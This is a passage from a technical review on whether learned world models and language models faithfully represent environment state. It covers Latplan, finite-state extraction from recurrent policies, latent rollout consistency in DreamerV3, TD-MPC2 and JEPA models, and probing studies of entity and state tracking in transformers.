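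Latplan is meant for environments that nobody has described, but Takata and Fukunaga point out that anyone who can write a program to perform these checks probably knows enough to use a better method. Without the program, there is no reliable way to choose among the 60 combinations of settings. Takata and Fukunaga propose a search that prefers states whose decoded images resemble the goal image in overall pixel statistics, since sliding a tile moves pixels without creating or destroying any. They report that this significantly increased the number of valid plans on tile puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi. The search would not suit LightsOut, where each press changes the balance of black and white.

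### Extracting a finite-state machine from a policy

Latplan trains a new encoder, so its bits don't show how an existing agent represents the puzzle. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) instead started with a trained recurrent agent and aimed to turn it into a Moore machine. A Moore machine has a finite list of memory states, one action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and observation.

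One method records the agent's latent states and processed observations, and trains a small autoencoder on each. The middle layers of these autoencoders can output only −1, 0 or 1. The method then inserts both autoencoders into the agent, so that everything it remembers or observes must pass through the discrete codes. If performance drops, the method trains the modified agent to reproduce the original's action probabilities. Finally, it runs the modified agent, records every transition between codes, and merges memory states wherever this leaves the behaviour unchanged.

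On small artificial tasks, where the correct machines were known, the method recovered them accurately. For the video game Pong, a machine with 3 memory states and 10 observations played perfectly. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that even a machine this small could be misleading. A single state often covered game frames with nothing obvious in common, because the merging preserved only behaviour.

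They went back to the unmerged machines and looked for decision points, memory states where the next state depends on the observation. They removed all but one branch at a decision point whenever this did not hurt the score.

| Task | Full machine: states, decision points | Merged machine: states, decision points | Decision points left after pruning | Score before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
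| Pong | 383, 0 | 3, 3 | 0 | 21, 21 |
| Boxing | 1,274, 0 | 19, 19 | 0 | 100, 100 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700, 102 | 30, 30 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7, 6 | 3, 2 | 2 | 500, 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426, 195 | 41, 41 | 184 | 180, 172 |

In all seven Atari games studied, a machine that ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of actions did as well as the full machine. This worked because the games were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same game. Some decision points were necessary for balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, where conditions vary.

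The two Pong machines support opposite interpretations of the agent. The merged machine suggests that the agent reacts to the screen and hardly needs memory, while the full machine looks like a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't depend on the screen. Both produce the same actions in the recorded games. The full machine has 383 memory states and 369 observations, which makes more than 141,000 combinations, and the recordings presumably cover only a small fraction of them. Merging can therefore combine states that might lead to different actions in the unrecorded combinations. To find out which interpretation is true of the network, an experimenter would have to create new combinations, for example by moving the ball partway through a game and watching whether the paddle follows.

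### Learning rules over named predicates

Another approach begins with names that people understand. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes symbolic world models that predict changes in predicates, relations between objects or causal processes instead of pixels. According to the survey, the most common world models in current robotics work with images or video.

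Vision-language models can supply the truth values of the atoms, as in the work of Athalye and colleagues. A learning program can then compare these values before and after each action to find the action's preconditions and effects.

Named predicates also carry over to new objects more easily than Latplan's bits, which describe one fixed environment. Asai and colleagues note that adding an object requires retraining. A rule about in(?x, ?y) can apply to a new cup unchanged if the vision-language model recognises the cup.

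Names don't make the symbols stable, though. Asai and colleagues argue that any system that connects symbols to observations can suffer from the stability problem. Suppose a robot successfully puts a cup in a drawer three times, and a vision-language model labels the scene just before each attempt. In the third image, the robot's arm hides the drawer, so the model answers "unknown", which counts as false.

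| Attempt | open(drawer) | holding(cup) | on(lamp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | false |
| 3 | false (really true) | true | true |

If the learning program keeps only atoms that were true before every success, it will drop open(drawer) from the preconditions. The planner may then send the robot to put a cup into a shut drawer. If the program tolerates one exception in three, it will keep open(drawer) but also on(lamp), and the robot will switch on the lamp unnecessarily. More examples would help the program rule out on(lamp), but they would not help it keep open(drawer) if the arm hides the drawer every time.

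The list of predicates can also be incomplete. If a wide cup needs the drawer open wider than a narrow one does, and the only predicate is open(drawer), no rule written with that predicate can be right for both cups. Latplan avoids this limitation because it learns its own distinctions, but people can't read the bits that encode them.

### Usable, understandable or faithful

The best route depends on what the symbols are for. Latplan builds its bits for a planner, and its plans depend on them. But a planner's usual guarantees, such as finding the shortest plan, hold only under the learned rules. In the best 2021 result, 14 of 270 plans were invalid, and many of the valid ones were longer than necessary.

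A finite-state machine stays closer to an existing agent, because the agent's own memory passes through the discrete codes. It is much less useful for planning, because its table gives the memory state that follows an observation but not the observation that follows an action. A planner therefore can't use it to work out how to reach a new goal. It is also faithful only in situations like those in the recordings, and further training after the codes are inserted may change how the network works.

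Named predicates are the easiest to understand, and a planner can use them if the labels and rules are accurate. But labels from a vision-language model describe the camera image rather than the agent, so a robot that ignores the drawer would get the same labels as one that tracks it. Researchers still need to probe or intervene on the robot's activations to connect open(drawer) with what the robot computes.

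## Whether latent dynamics follow the environment's state changes

Latplan sometimes produced plans that were correct under its learned rules but impossible in the puzzle. An agent whose latent world model uses vectors instead of bits can make the same mistake. It chooses actions by their predicted results, so its plans will fail if the predictions drift from what the actions do.

### Two conditions for a faithful model

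Let r be the function that takes a state of the environment to the agent's latent state, by way of the camera and the encoder. Writing the latent state as r(s) assumes that the encoder has received enough past images to work out s, including anything hidden in a shut drawer. Let f be the environment's true transition function and f̂ the learned one. Transition consistency requires

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

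for every state s and action a. This is the test from the kitchen example in which the predicted result of picking up the cup had to match the encoding of the scene afterwards.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call this condition dynamics equivariance. They call a latent world model faithful if r is also injective, so that different environment states never share a latent state. Their definition is therefore stricter than an MDP homomorphism, which may merge states.

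A model can violate transition consistency even if every variable is readable. In the invented kitchen example, the latent state is (2, 2) when the robot holds the cup beside the open drawer, and (2, 0) once the cup is in the drawer. Suppose the encoder gets every step right, but the dynamics function, given (2, 2) and the action "put the cup in the drawer", returns (0, 2), which stands for an open drawer with the cup on the table. Probes would still read all three variables perfectly at every step, but a planner would predict that the action leaves the cup on the table and would never choose it.

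The opposite failure is a latent state that is easy to predict because it contains almost no information. If the encoder returns (0, 0) for every image and the dynamics function returns (0, 0) for every action, the predicted latent state always matches the encoded one. A model trained only to match its own predictions can learn this solution, so developers add another objective, such as reconstructing the image, predicting the reward or keeping the latent states spread out.

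A partial collapse is harder to notice. Suppose the encoder records only the colour of the cup, 1 for red and −1 for blue. No action changes the colour, so a dynamics function that returns its input unchanged always predicts the next latent state correctly, even though the latent state contains no information about the drawer.

Transition consistency is also stricter than a symbolic planner needs. If the model predicts (1.9, 0.3) instead of (2, 0), the equation does not hold, but the rules for reading the variables still give an open drawer with the cup inside. The small error matters mainly when the model predicts several steps ahead, because each prediction starts from the previous one.

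### Latent rollout consistency

Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how far such predictions drift. The model encodes the start of an episode, then predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions alone, without any new observations. Let ẑ be the predicted latent state, z the one that the encoder infers from what actually happened, and z̄ the average of z over all episodes. Then

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²,

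where both sums run over episodes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compute an R² for each coordinate and weight it by the coordinate's variance, which gives the same number. As with a probe's R², a perfect model scores 100% and one that always predicts the average scores 0%.

The model that records only the cup's colour would also score 100%, so LRC means little unless probes can also decode the state. The weighting can also hide errors. If the gripper's position accounts for 99% of the variance in the latent state and the drawer's for 1%, a model that predicts the gripper perfectly and always guesses the average for the drawer scores 99%.

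Reward provides information that neither LRC nor decoding does. In the cart-and-pole experiment, noisy transitions lowered both reward and LRC but didn't hurt decoding. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider instead kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoding, LRC dropped sharply, although decoding remained good and reward could remain high. A low LRC therefore indicates that the model is not faithful, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will fail.

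### Three world models on three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three kinds of trained model. DreamerV3 learns from rewards and from reconstructing its observations, while TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstruction. LeWM (LeWorldModel) uses neither rewards nor reconstruction. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict the latent state of the next image rather than the image itself, with a regulariser to prevent collapse. Because LeWM has no controller, they added a planner that tries out action sequences inside the model.

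In the Pendulum task the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. In CartPole it does the same by moving a cart under the pole, and in Reacher it moves a two-jointed arm to a target. The researchers trained every model both on the simulator's state variables and on images, with four random starting points for each combination. They measured LRC on 1,000 episodes per task, using random actions to cover a wide range of states.

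The table gives results for CartPole. Each cell has LRC at 10 steps, followed by the error of nonlinear probes for velocity. This error is a percentage of the error of a control probe with shuffled labels, so lower is better.

| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 95.2%, 2.3% | 97.4%, 1.2% | 100.0%, 0.7% |
| Images, usual set-up | 63.8%, 9.5% | 29.6%, 11.5% | 96.7%, 10.2% |
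| Images and true velocities | 37.9%, 8.1% | 80.8%, 1.9% | 99.6%, 1.3% |
| One image at a time | – | 27.7%, 130.6% | 79.4%, 130.4% |
| One image and true velocities | – | 79.5%, 1.8% | 99.3%, 1.3% |

(TD-MPC2 and LeWM normally receive three images at once. DreamerV3 always receives one and relies on its recurrent memory, so the last two rows don't apply to it.)

High reward did not require accurate rollouts. The TD-MPC2 version in the last row earned a reward of 865 with an LRC of 5.0% at 30 steps, while the version trained on state variables earned 878 with an LRC of 83.4%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on reward permits task-specific shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks compensate for errors in the dynamics model. The agent also gets a new image at every step, so it rarely has to rely on an old prediction.

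LeWM, by contrast, predicted well over 10 steps from images but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from state variables. LeWM's planner relies only on these predictions, and swinging the pole up takes longer than even 30 steps (0.6 seconds).

Across the three tasks, probes decoded positions with errors of 0–7% in most conditions and velocities with errors of 3–22%. The gap makes sense because a photograph of a half-open drawer doesn't show whether the drawer is opening, closing or still. Prediction errors were largest in states with high velocities, where the system changes fastest.

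To test this explanation, the researchers gave the models the true velocities when encoding observations, but not while predicting ahead. LRC at 10 steps rose by about 50 points for TD-MPC2 and to nearly 100% for LeWM. Missing velocities therefore explain part of the gap between images and state variables, but LeWM's reward rose only to 178. For DreamerV3, LRC fell. The researchers suspect this was due to a mismatch, because the velocities were available to its estimate after each observation but not to the prediction it makes beforehand.

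The fourth row of the table also shows why LRC should be read alongside decoding results. With one image at a time, probes on LeWM did worse for velocity than the shuffled-label control, but LRC was still 79.4%. Apparently, a latent state can be fairly predictable over a fifth of a second without containing the velocities, like the latent state that recorded only the cup's colour.

### The same information in harder coordinates

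Images also differ from state variables because they depend on the state through a complicated nonlinear function. To isolate this difference, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's five state variables through fixed random network layers before giving them to the models. The layers were invertible, so they preserved all the information, including the velocities.

LeWM's reward and LRC both fell as the number of layers increased, and its planner solved the task only with no layers or one. The error in decoding positions rose from about 0.5% with one layer to more than 1.5% with two. Even such small errors matter because the planner has to build long predictions on them. A perfect probe could have recovered the state from the scrambled input, so the failure comes from what the training objective led the encoder and the dynamics to learn.

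Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, not as proof that every latent world model has these faults. They tested three families of models on small, deterministic tasks with continuous variables. None of the tasks has a variable like open(drawer), which changes from false to true and then stays true. Such a variable could be easier to predict than a velocity, because most actions don't change it, or harder, because one missed change makes the prediction wrong at every later step.

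### Better than memory, but not under intervention

A model might produce good rollouts by recalling similar trajectories from its training data. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 35 TD-MPC2 models trained on a pendulum, with five random seeds for each of seven settings. It compared them mainly with a program that finds the most similar stored observation and repeats what followed it.

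In the pendulum test, the models' predicted latent states were mapped linearly onto the observations, and the resulting path was scored, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction of no motion. At 10 steps, models with the standard settings scored 0.58 and the memory-based program scored 0.28. The models' advantage was statistically significant in six of the seven settings at 10 steps and in two at 5 steps. At 25 steps, no setting did significantly better than predicting no motion. A path with the wrong timing can still score well, so even the 10-step result doesn't show that the models had learned the pendulum's equation.

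Francisco and colleagues then changed part of the latent state and compared the effect on the predicted path with the effect of the corresponding change in the simulator. If the change had no effect on a model's predictions, the error would be 1. With the standard settings, the error was 1.00 at 5 steps, 1.61 at 10 and 2.09 at 25, so at the longer horizons the predictions changed in the wrong way rather than too little. The intervention covered only certain directions and relied on a linear map, and the models may store the relevant dynamics elsewhere or nonlinearly. The test is still more demanding than LRC because it requires the model to predict correctly from a state it did not reach on its own.

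*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) reports a similar split in models that predict images, touch or a robot's own movements. A linear probe could read some physical parameters that the models' forecasts did not depend on, and the forecasts depended on others that the probe could not read.

### Improving the dynamics without state labels

One way to get better rollouts is to train on longer ones. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, trained models from images and actions without rewards or state labels. Their loss compares predictions with encoded observations at every step up to a horizon K,

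Σⱼ wⱼ ‖zₜ₊ⱼ − ẑₜ₊ⱼ‖² + a penalty against collapse,

where j runs from 1 to K and the wⱼ are weights. The network predicts the latent state's rate of change, and the next state is the current one plus that rate times the length of the step.

Because collapse can improve a model's LRC score, they added equivariance accuracy (EQA), which counts a prediction as correct only if the predicted latent state is closer to the true future one than to any of 512 alternatives. A model that recorded only the cup's colour would score badly, because many of the alternatives would have a cup of the same colour. The table shows LRC and EQA for predictions one second ahead, averaged over the tasks, and the reward for each task out of 1,000. All models worked from images.

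| Model | LRC | EQA | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 52.7% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 1.7% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, contrastive version | 97.7% | 70.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The gains in LRC are partly expected, because the training loss penalises nearly the same errors that LRC measures. The rewards on Pendulum and Reacher are more independent evidence that the predictions became useful. LeWM's scores also depend on the test. It succeeded 81.6% of the time on Reacher under its own protocol, where the goal is 25 steps away.

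CartPole from images remained unsolved, and LRC was again misleading there. For a second version of world2vec, which uses LeWM's regulariser, lengthening the training horizon from 1 step to 40 raised LRC from 0% to 88.9%, but the R² for decoding the state rose only from 38.4% to 38.9%. The model had become much better at predicting a latent state that still left out most of the physical state. With scrambled state variables instead of images, both versions solved CartPole even after five layers of mixing, so training on longer rollouts does seem to help with the difficulty that LeWM could not overcome.

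*Delta-JEPA* (2026) trains a model so that the change between latent states can be used to predict the action that caused it. In a simple navigation task, the study used probes to predict the change in physical state from the change in latent state. For an earlier model, Sub-JEPA, the better of two probes reached a correlation of 0.997 for the state itself but only 0.928 for its changes. For Delta-JEPA, both correlations were at least 0.997.

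### Training on measured physical state

Researchers can also put the state variables into the training. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, kept LeWM's architecture and added two small networks, or heads, that they discarded after training. The state head predicts the robot's joint angles, gripper opening and hand position from a single latent state. The transition head takes two latent states and predicts how far the joints moved between them. The loss for their model, PSG-JEPA, is

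LeWM's loss + 0.1 × (state error + transition error).

Decoding improved most for the variable that LeWM had encoded worst, the rotation of the robot's hand. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the correlation between the probe's prediction and the true rotation was at most 0.11 for LeWM, and 0.98 for PSG-JEPA.

Yan and colleagues tested planning by training a separate network to choose actions from the current and goal latent states. After five passes through the data, the success rate was 95.0% with PSG-JEPA and 80.7% with LeWM. Removing one head at a time showed that better decoding was not the main reason for the difference.

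| Training | Average correlation of linear state probes | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.68 | 80.7% |
| State head only | 0.93 | 81.3% |
| Transition head only | 0.69 | 93.3% |
| Both heads | 0.94 | 95.0% |

The state head made the variables readable and did almost nothing for planning. The transition head did the opposite.

In policy learning, PSG-JEPA succeeded on 85.3% of attempts across ten simulated tasks, compared with 77.7% for LeWM. A version of LeWM trained to predict actions reached 82.6%, which is within the variation between training runs. On a real two-armed robot, average success over three tasks rose from 60.0% to 79.3%.

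These control results don't test the learned dynamics, because neither the planning network nor the policies use the model's predictions. Yan and colleagues tested the predictions separately. After 30 predicted steps, PSG-JEPA's squared error was 67% lower than LeWM's on the cube task and 39% lower on a task with more objects. This error, unlike LRC, isn't divided by the variance of the latent states, so a more compressed latent space would also lower it. But both models use the same regulariser to control that variance, so the lower error probably reflects better predictions.

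Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planned with the learned dynamics in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*. Their model predicts the full physical state from two consecutive latent states, which lets it include velocities. It also predicts the action between the two states. The table gives the percentage of goals reached, with LeWM's figures taken from its original publication.

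| Task | LeWM | Action prediction only | Action prediction and state alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 87 | 94 | 100 |
| Reacher | 86 | 63 | 85 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 96 | 83 | 98 |
| OGBench-Cube (robot arm) | 74 | 85 | 87 |

State alignment made a large difference on Reacher and PushT, but on OGBench-Cube the gain over action prediction alone was about three of 150 trials. Liu and colleagues report no probe scores or rollout errors, so their results can't show whether planning improved because the dynamics became more faithful.

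### Readable, predictable and useful

An encoder and a dynamics model that train together can settle on latent states that only that dynamics model can predict well. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-x*, tested for this by freezing the encoder and training a new dynamics model from scratch. If the new model predicts well, the latent states must be easy to predict under different actions.

JEPA-x encodes both the images and the physical state of the simulated scene. A shared dynamics model starts from either encoding and is trained to predict the next latent state of both. JEPA-x discards the encoder for physical states after training, so the robot works from images alone. On a collection of tabletop tasks, a new dynamics model's error, relative to predicting no change, was 0.361 with LeWM's training method and 0.104 with JEPA-x. Average success at control rose from 53.6% to 78.2%.

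Wen and colleagues also trained a model only to output the physical state. This made the state easier to decode, but left prediction and control close to the LeWM baseline. The result agrees with Yan and colleagues' experiment that kept only the state head. Both results suggest that labels help control much more when they shape how latent states change than when they only make each state easier to decode.

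For building a robot whose latent states people can monitor, a match created by such training is as useful as one that arises without it, provided it holds up in new situations. But it can't show that agents learn to track physical state on their own, because a probe should find the hand's rotation in the latent state once a loss has pushed it there. The informative result on that question is LeWM's correlation of 0.11, which shows that learning to predict the next latent state did not make the rotation readable.

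Some of the improvements go beyond what the labels required, which makes them better evidence of changed dynamics than the probe scores. Yan and colleagues did not train PSG-JEPA on 30-step rollouts, and Wen and colleagues never gave their new dynamics model the physical state.

The labels also cover only what somebody chose to measure, which for PSG-JEPA is the robot's own body. Planning also improved in a test environment with a drawer, but the probes covered only the robot, and only in the cube task. Researchers could decode the drawer's position from latent states predicted several steps ahead and compare it with the position in the simulator. Since the labels don't include the drawer, a good match would show that the model had learned to track it from the images.

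## Whether sequence models keep a running state

A latent world model carries a vector forward from step to step, so researchers can compare that vector with the environment at any time. A transformer that reads a written history doesn't have to carry anything forward, because the whole text remains available to it. It may still keep track of every object as it reads, or it may work out the answer from the relevant sentences only when a question comes.

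### Updating a state or assembling an answer

Suppose a language model receives a log of events in the kitchen, such as "The robot moved the cup to the drawer", and then has to complete "The cup is in the". A running state is a latent state that the model updates at every event:

zₜ = u(zₜ₋₁, eₜ),

where eₜ is the latest event. An assembled answer is a value that the model computes from the events e₁, …, eₜ when the question arrives. Both methods can be right every time, but they predict different results for probes.

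| Where the probe reads | Running state | Assembled answer |
|---|---|---|
| End of each event, before the question | every variable | little beyond that event |
| Last token of the question | every variable | the variable in question |

A model that assembles its answer might still apply the relevant events in order, one per layer. Probes at the last token would then decode the cup's earlier locations from earlier layers and its current location from later ones. If the model combines all the events at once, this sequence should not appear.

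Whether a model keeps a running state also depends on its architecture. A recurrent network has to keep one. In a transformer such as the Othello network, each update that depends on the previous one needs another layer, so a 40-layer model can't apply 100 events one after another in a single pass.

### Entity states in early language models

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed two early models, BART and T5, for the situation that a text describes. They used texts from Alchemy, which list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them, and from TextWorld, a text-based game with rooms, chests and keys. The probes labelled each ground atom as true, false or unknown, and an entity counted as correct only if every atom about it was right. The table gives percentages.

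| | Alchemy: entities | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume no change | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The researchers also edited the representations, which changed the models' generated text in predictable ways. They interpreted the results as evidence that the models simulate the state of entities, at least in part.

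However, these results don't show that the models keep a running state. The encoders of BART and T5 read in both directions, so the representation of a token at the start of the text can carry information from the end. For Alchemy, the probe read each beaker's contents from the representations of the words that first described it, which come before all the instructions. It also used a different set of tokens for each beaker, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a single vector held the whole state.

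### Objects in boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read only from left to right. Each prompt places objects in seven boxes, then describes up to 12 operations that put a new object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Most experiments use CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and extra training on code.

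The researchers trained three sets of linear probes on the last token, with one probe for each of 100 possible objects:

- The global probes predicted which of the seven boxes held the object, or that none did.
- The local probes predicted whether the object was in the box that the question asked about.
- The mention probes predicted whether the text had mentioned the object at all.

For objects that the text mentioned, the global probes stayed below 0.3 in every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes came close to 0.9. The mention probes also did well, so the last token contained information about the rest of the scene, but not about which object was in which box.

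The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates the difference, because a local probe has an easier task. If the text mentions seven objects and one is in the box, a probe that always answers "not in this box" would score 86%. Recall and precision are more informative, and Tang and colleagues report them for CodeLlama's local states at three places in the text.

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
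|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last token of the question | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first and last rows look the same in accuracy, but a probe could reliably identify the box's contents only at the last token. This supports the idea that the model assembles the contents after it reads the question.

CodeLlama was also bad at the task. When the box wasn't empty, it listed exactly the right objects in only 2% to 29% of cases, depending on how many operations had affected the box. A model that often gets the state wrong might not have a complete state for probes to find. The global probes also did poorly on Llama-3.1-70B, which is better at the task but was still right in only 26% to 56% of cases with the plain prompt used for probing. With two worked examples in the prompt, it was right in 57% to 91% of cases,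 so probing it with that prompt would have been a stronger test.

Tang and colleagues then probed the last token for the box's earlier contents, using only texts that the model had completed correctly. They found no progression from older contents in earlier layers to newer contents in later layers. The model therefore seems to combine the operations in parallel, at least as far as linear probes can detect.

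### A removal that applies everywhere

The researchers patched the outputs of attention heads between texts to find out how the model combines the operations. For an object placed in a box, the process works roughly as follows.

1. At the box number in the "put" sentence, early layers record the position of the object.
2. When the same box number appears in the question, later heads look back to that earlier mention and retrieve the position.
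3. Heads at the last token use the position to find the object's name in the text and raise its score as the next word.

So the model passes along a pointer to a place in the text and looks up the object only at the end. It handles the objects in the opening description similarly.

This can't work for removal, because the earlier sentence that put the object in the box is still there. The model has to suppress the object's name somehow. Adding a "remove" sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but the removed object's score rose less, so the object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the removal concerned a box the question didn't ask about.

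Tang and colleagues suspected that the model attaches a "removed" tag to the object. They trained probes to classify each combination of object and box as absent, present or removed, and the probes worked at both the object's name and the box number in the "remove" sentence. Erasing the probe's directions at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, but erasing them at the box number had no effect. So the probes could read which box the object had left, but the model didn't use that information, and the tag it used applied to the object in every box.

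In the original texts this shortcut is harmless, because no two objects share a name and nobody removes an object from the wrong box. But it should cause failures when those conditions don't hold, and the researchers wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases. In the table, "failure" means the model left out the object, and "repair" is the share of those failures in which erasing the tag at one layer made the model include it.

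| Case | 13B: failure | 13B: repair | 70B: failure | 70B: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is in Box 3, and someone removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a cup, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Someone removes the cup from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

In ordinary texts with one removal, CodeLlama named 83% of the objects it should have named, so its usual rate of omissions can't explain failure rates this high. The middle case is the clearest test. The first is less clear because its instruction is impossible to carry out, and a person might assume that the writer meant Box 3.

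The repair was only partial, even though the figures are for the layer where it worked best. The larger model's 50% in the last row means very little, because it is based on about three failures (1% of 300 texts). Tang and colleagues attribute CodeLlama's low figure in that row to the order of events. Even without the tag, the model has to work out that the "put" came after the "remove".

### Combining updates across layers

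Small models trained on a different task do combine updates in a structured way. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on sequences of 100 permutations, each of which rearranges three or five objects. The model had to output the current order after each permutation.

Applying the permutations one at a time would take 100 layers. But a model can also combine neighbouring permutations first:

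a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄).

One layer can combine pairs of permutations, the next pairs of pairs, and so on. After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of up to 2ˡ permutations, so seven layers are enough for 100. A state probe at layer 3 should then succeed only at about the first eight positions, and that number should double with each layer.

Probes and patching both showed this pattern in some models. Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the rest by a similar doubling process. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models without the odd-or-even step generally did better on longer sequences. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step updating, and they caution that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for either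 method.

These models don't carry a running state through the sequence either. In the middle layers, a vector late in the sequence represents the effect of the last few permutations, regardless of the order before them. An experimenter who probed those layers for the current order wouldn't find it, even though the model had already done much of the computation needed to produce it.

Training may be one reason for the contrast with the boxes. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to give the state after every event, whereas CodeLlama learned from ordinary text and code. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects in each operation matters. After "somebody moved the cup to Box 2", sentences about other objects can't change where the cup is, so the last sentence about the cup is enough to locate it. But if somebody swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2, the result depends on every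 earlier swap.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this distinction with four levels of difficulty, illustrated with examples from programming: setting a variable once, overwriting it with a new value, updating it from its own value (x = x + 5), and assigning one variable to another or swapping the two. The operations on boxes are mostly overwriting. Permutations of three objects belong to the third level and permutations of five to the fourth.

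Current Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their scores dropped sharply as the sequences grew longer, and were nearly zero on the hardest problems. One would expect this pattern from models that look up the last relevant event, but the scores alone can't show how the models arrived at their answers.

The same benchmark tested networks trained directly on its problems. Those with recurrent parts handled much longer sequences than they had trained on at the first three levels, and to a limited extent at the fourth. Transformers failed to do so even at the first. One of the recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet, stores a matrix S and updates it at every token:

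Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ.

Here k works like an address, v is the value to store there, and α controls how much of the old matrix is kept. When α is 1 and k has length 1, setting β to 1 makes the update replace whatever was stored at k with v. If β is instead 2, v is zero and k points along the difference between two addresses, the update swaps the values stored at them. A running state that handles swaps is therefore easy to build into this design, provided β can go above 1.

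### Same state, same continuations

Probing and patching require access to a network's activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that uses only a model's outputs. The test applies to worlds with finitely many states, in which the current state and the next event determine the next state.

For example, suppose a drawer holds at most two cups, and the only events are putting in a cup and emptying the drawer.

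| State | After "put" | After "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cups | 1 cup | 0 cups |
| 1 cup | 2 cups | 0 cups |
| 2 cups | not allowed | 0 cups |

The histories "put" and "put, put, empty, put" both leave one cup in the drawer, so a model should allow the same continuations after both, a requirement Vafa and colleagues call compression. Their second requirement, distinction, is that histories leading to different states should differ in at least one allowed continuation. An empty drawer and a drawer with one cup allow the same next events, so only a longer continuation can separate them. The sequence "put, put" does so because it is possible from an empty drawer but not from one that holds a cup.

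A model that always allows both events passes the compression test but fails every distinction test. A model that counts cups but ignores "empty" can distinguish zero cups from one in simple histories. But it fails the compression test because after "put, put, empty, put" it counts three cups and allows no more.

For distinction, recall is the share of the shortest separating continuations that the model allows after one history but not the other. For compression, no continuation should separate the two histories, so a pair scores 1 if the test finds none that do and 0 if it finds any.

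The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths, or random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
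| Changed street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The weak scores had practical consequences. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the share of the shortest-path model's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% of the turns lowered it to 6%. The random-walk model's share fell much less.

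The compression test is strict, though. It samples 30 continuations after one history, and the pair fails if the model assigns too low a probability to even one turn after the other history. If each continuation had 50 turns and errors were independent, a disagreement at about one turn in 2,200 would lower the score to 0.50. The random-walk model may therefore have had a mostly accurate map with scattered errors. This explanation is less convincing for the other two models, which had much lower scores and broke down after small detours.

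Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tried to improve compression by training models to predict several steps ahead. In theory, this brings the latent states of histories that share a future closer together, but it can also create false shortcuts. When a tiny model learned the routes A → C → E and B → D → E this way, it also strengthened the link from A to D, which appeared in neither route. The researchers therefore added a loss that ties each prediction to the latent state the model actually reaches later, and they report more legal routes and better recovery from disturbances.

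### Learning a new task from the state

A model might represent the state and still not rely on it when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this with an "inductive bias probe". For the drawer, the steps would be:

1. Assign each state a random label, for example 1 for no cups, 0 for one cup and 1 for two cups.
2. Fine-tune the trained model on a few histories with these labels.
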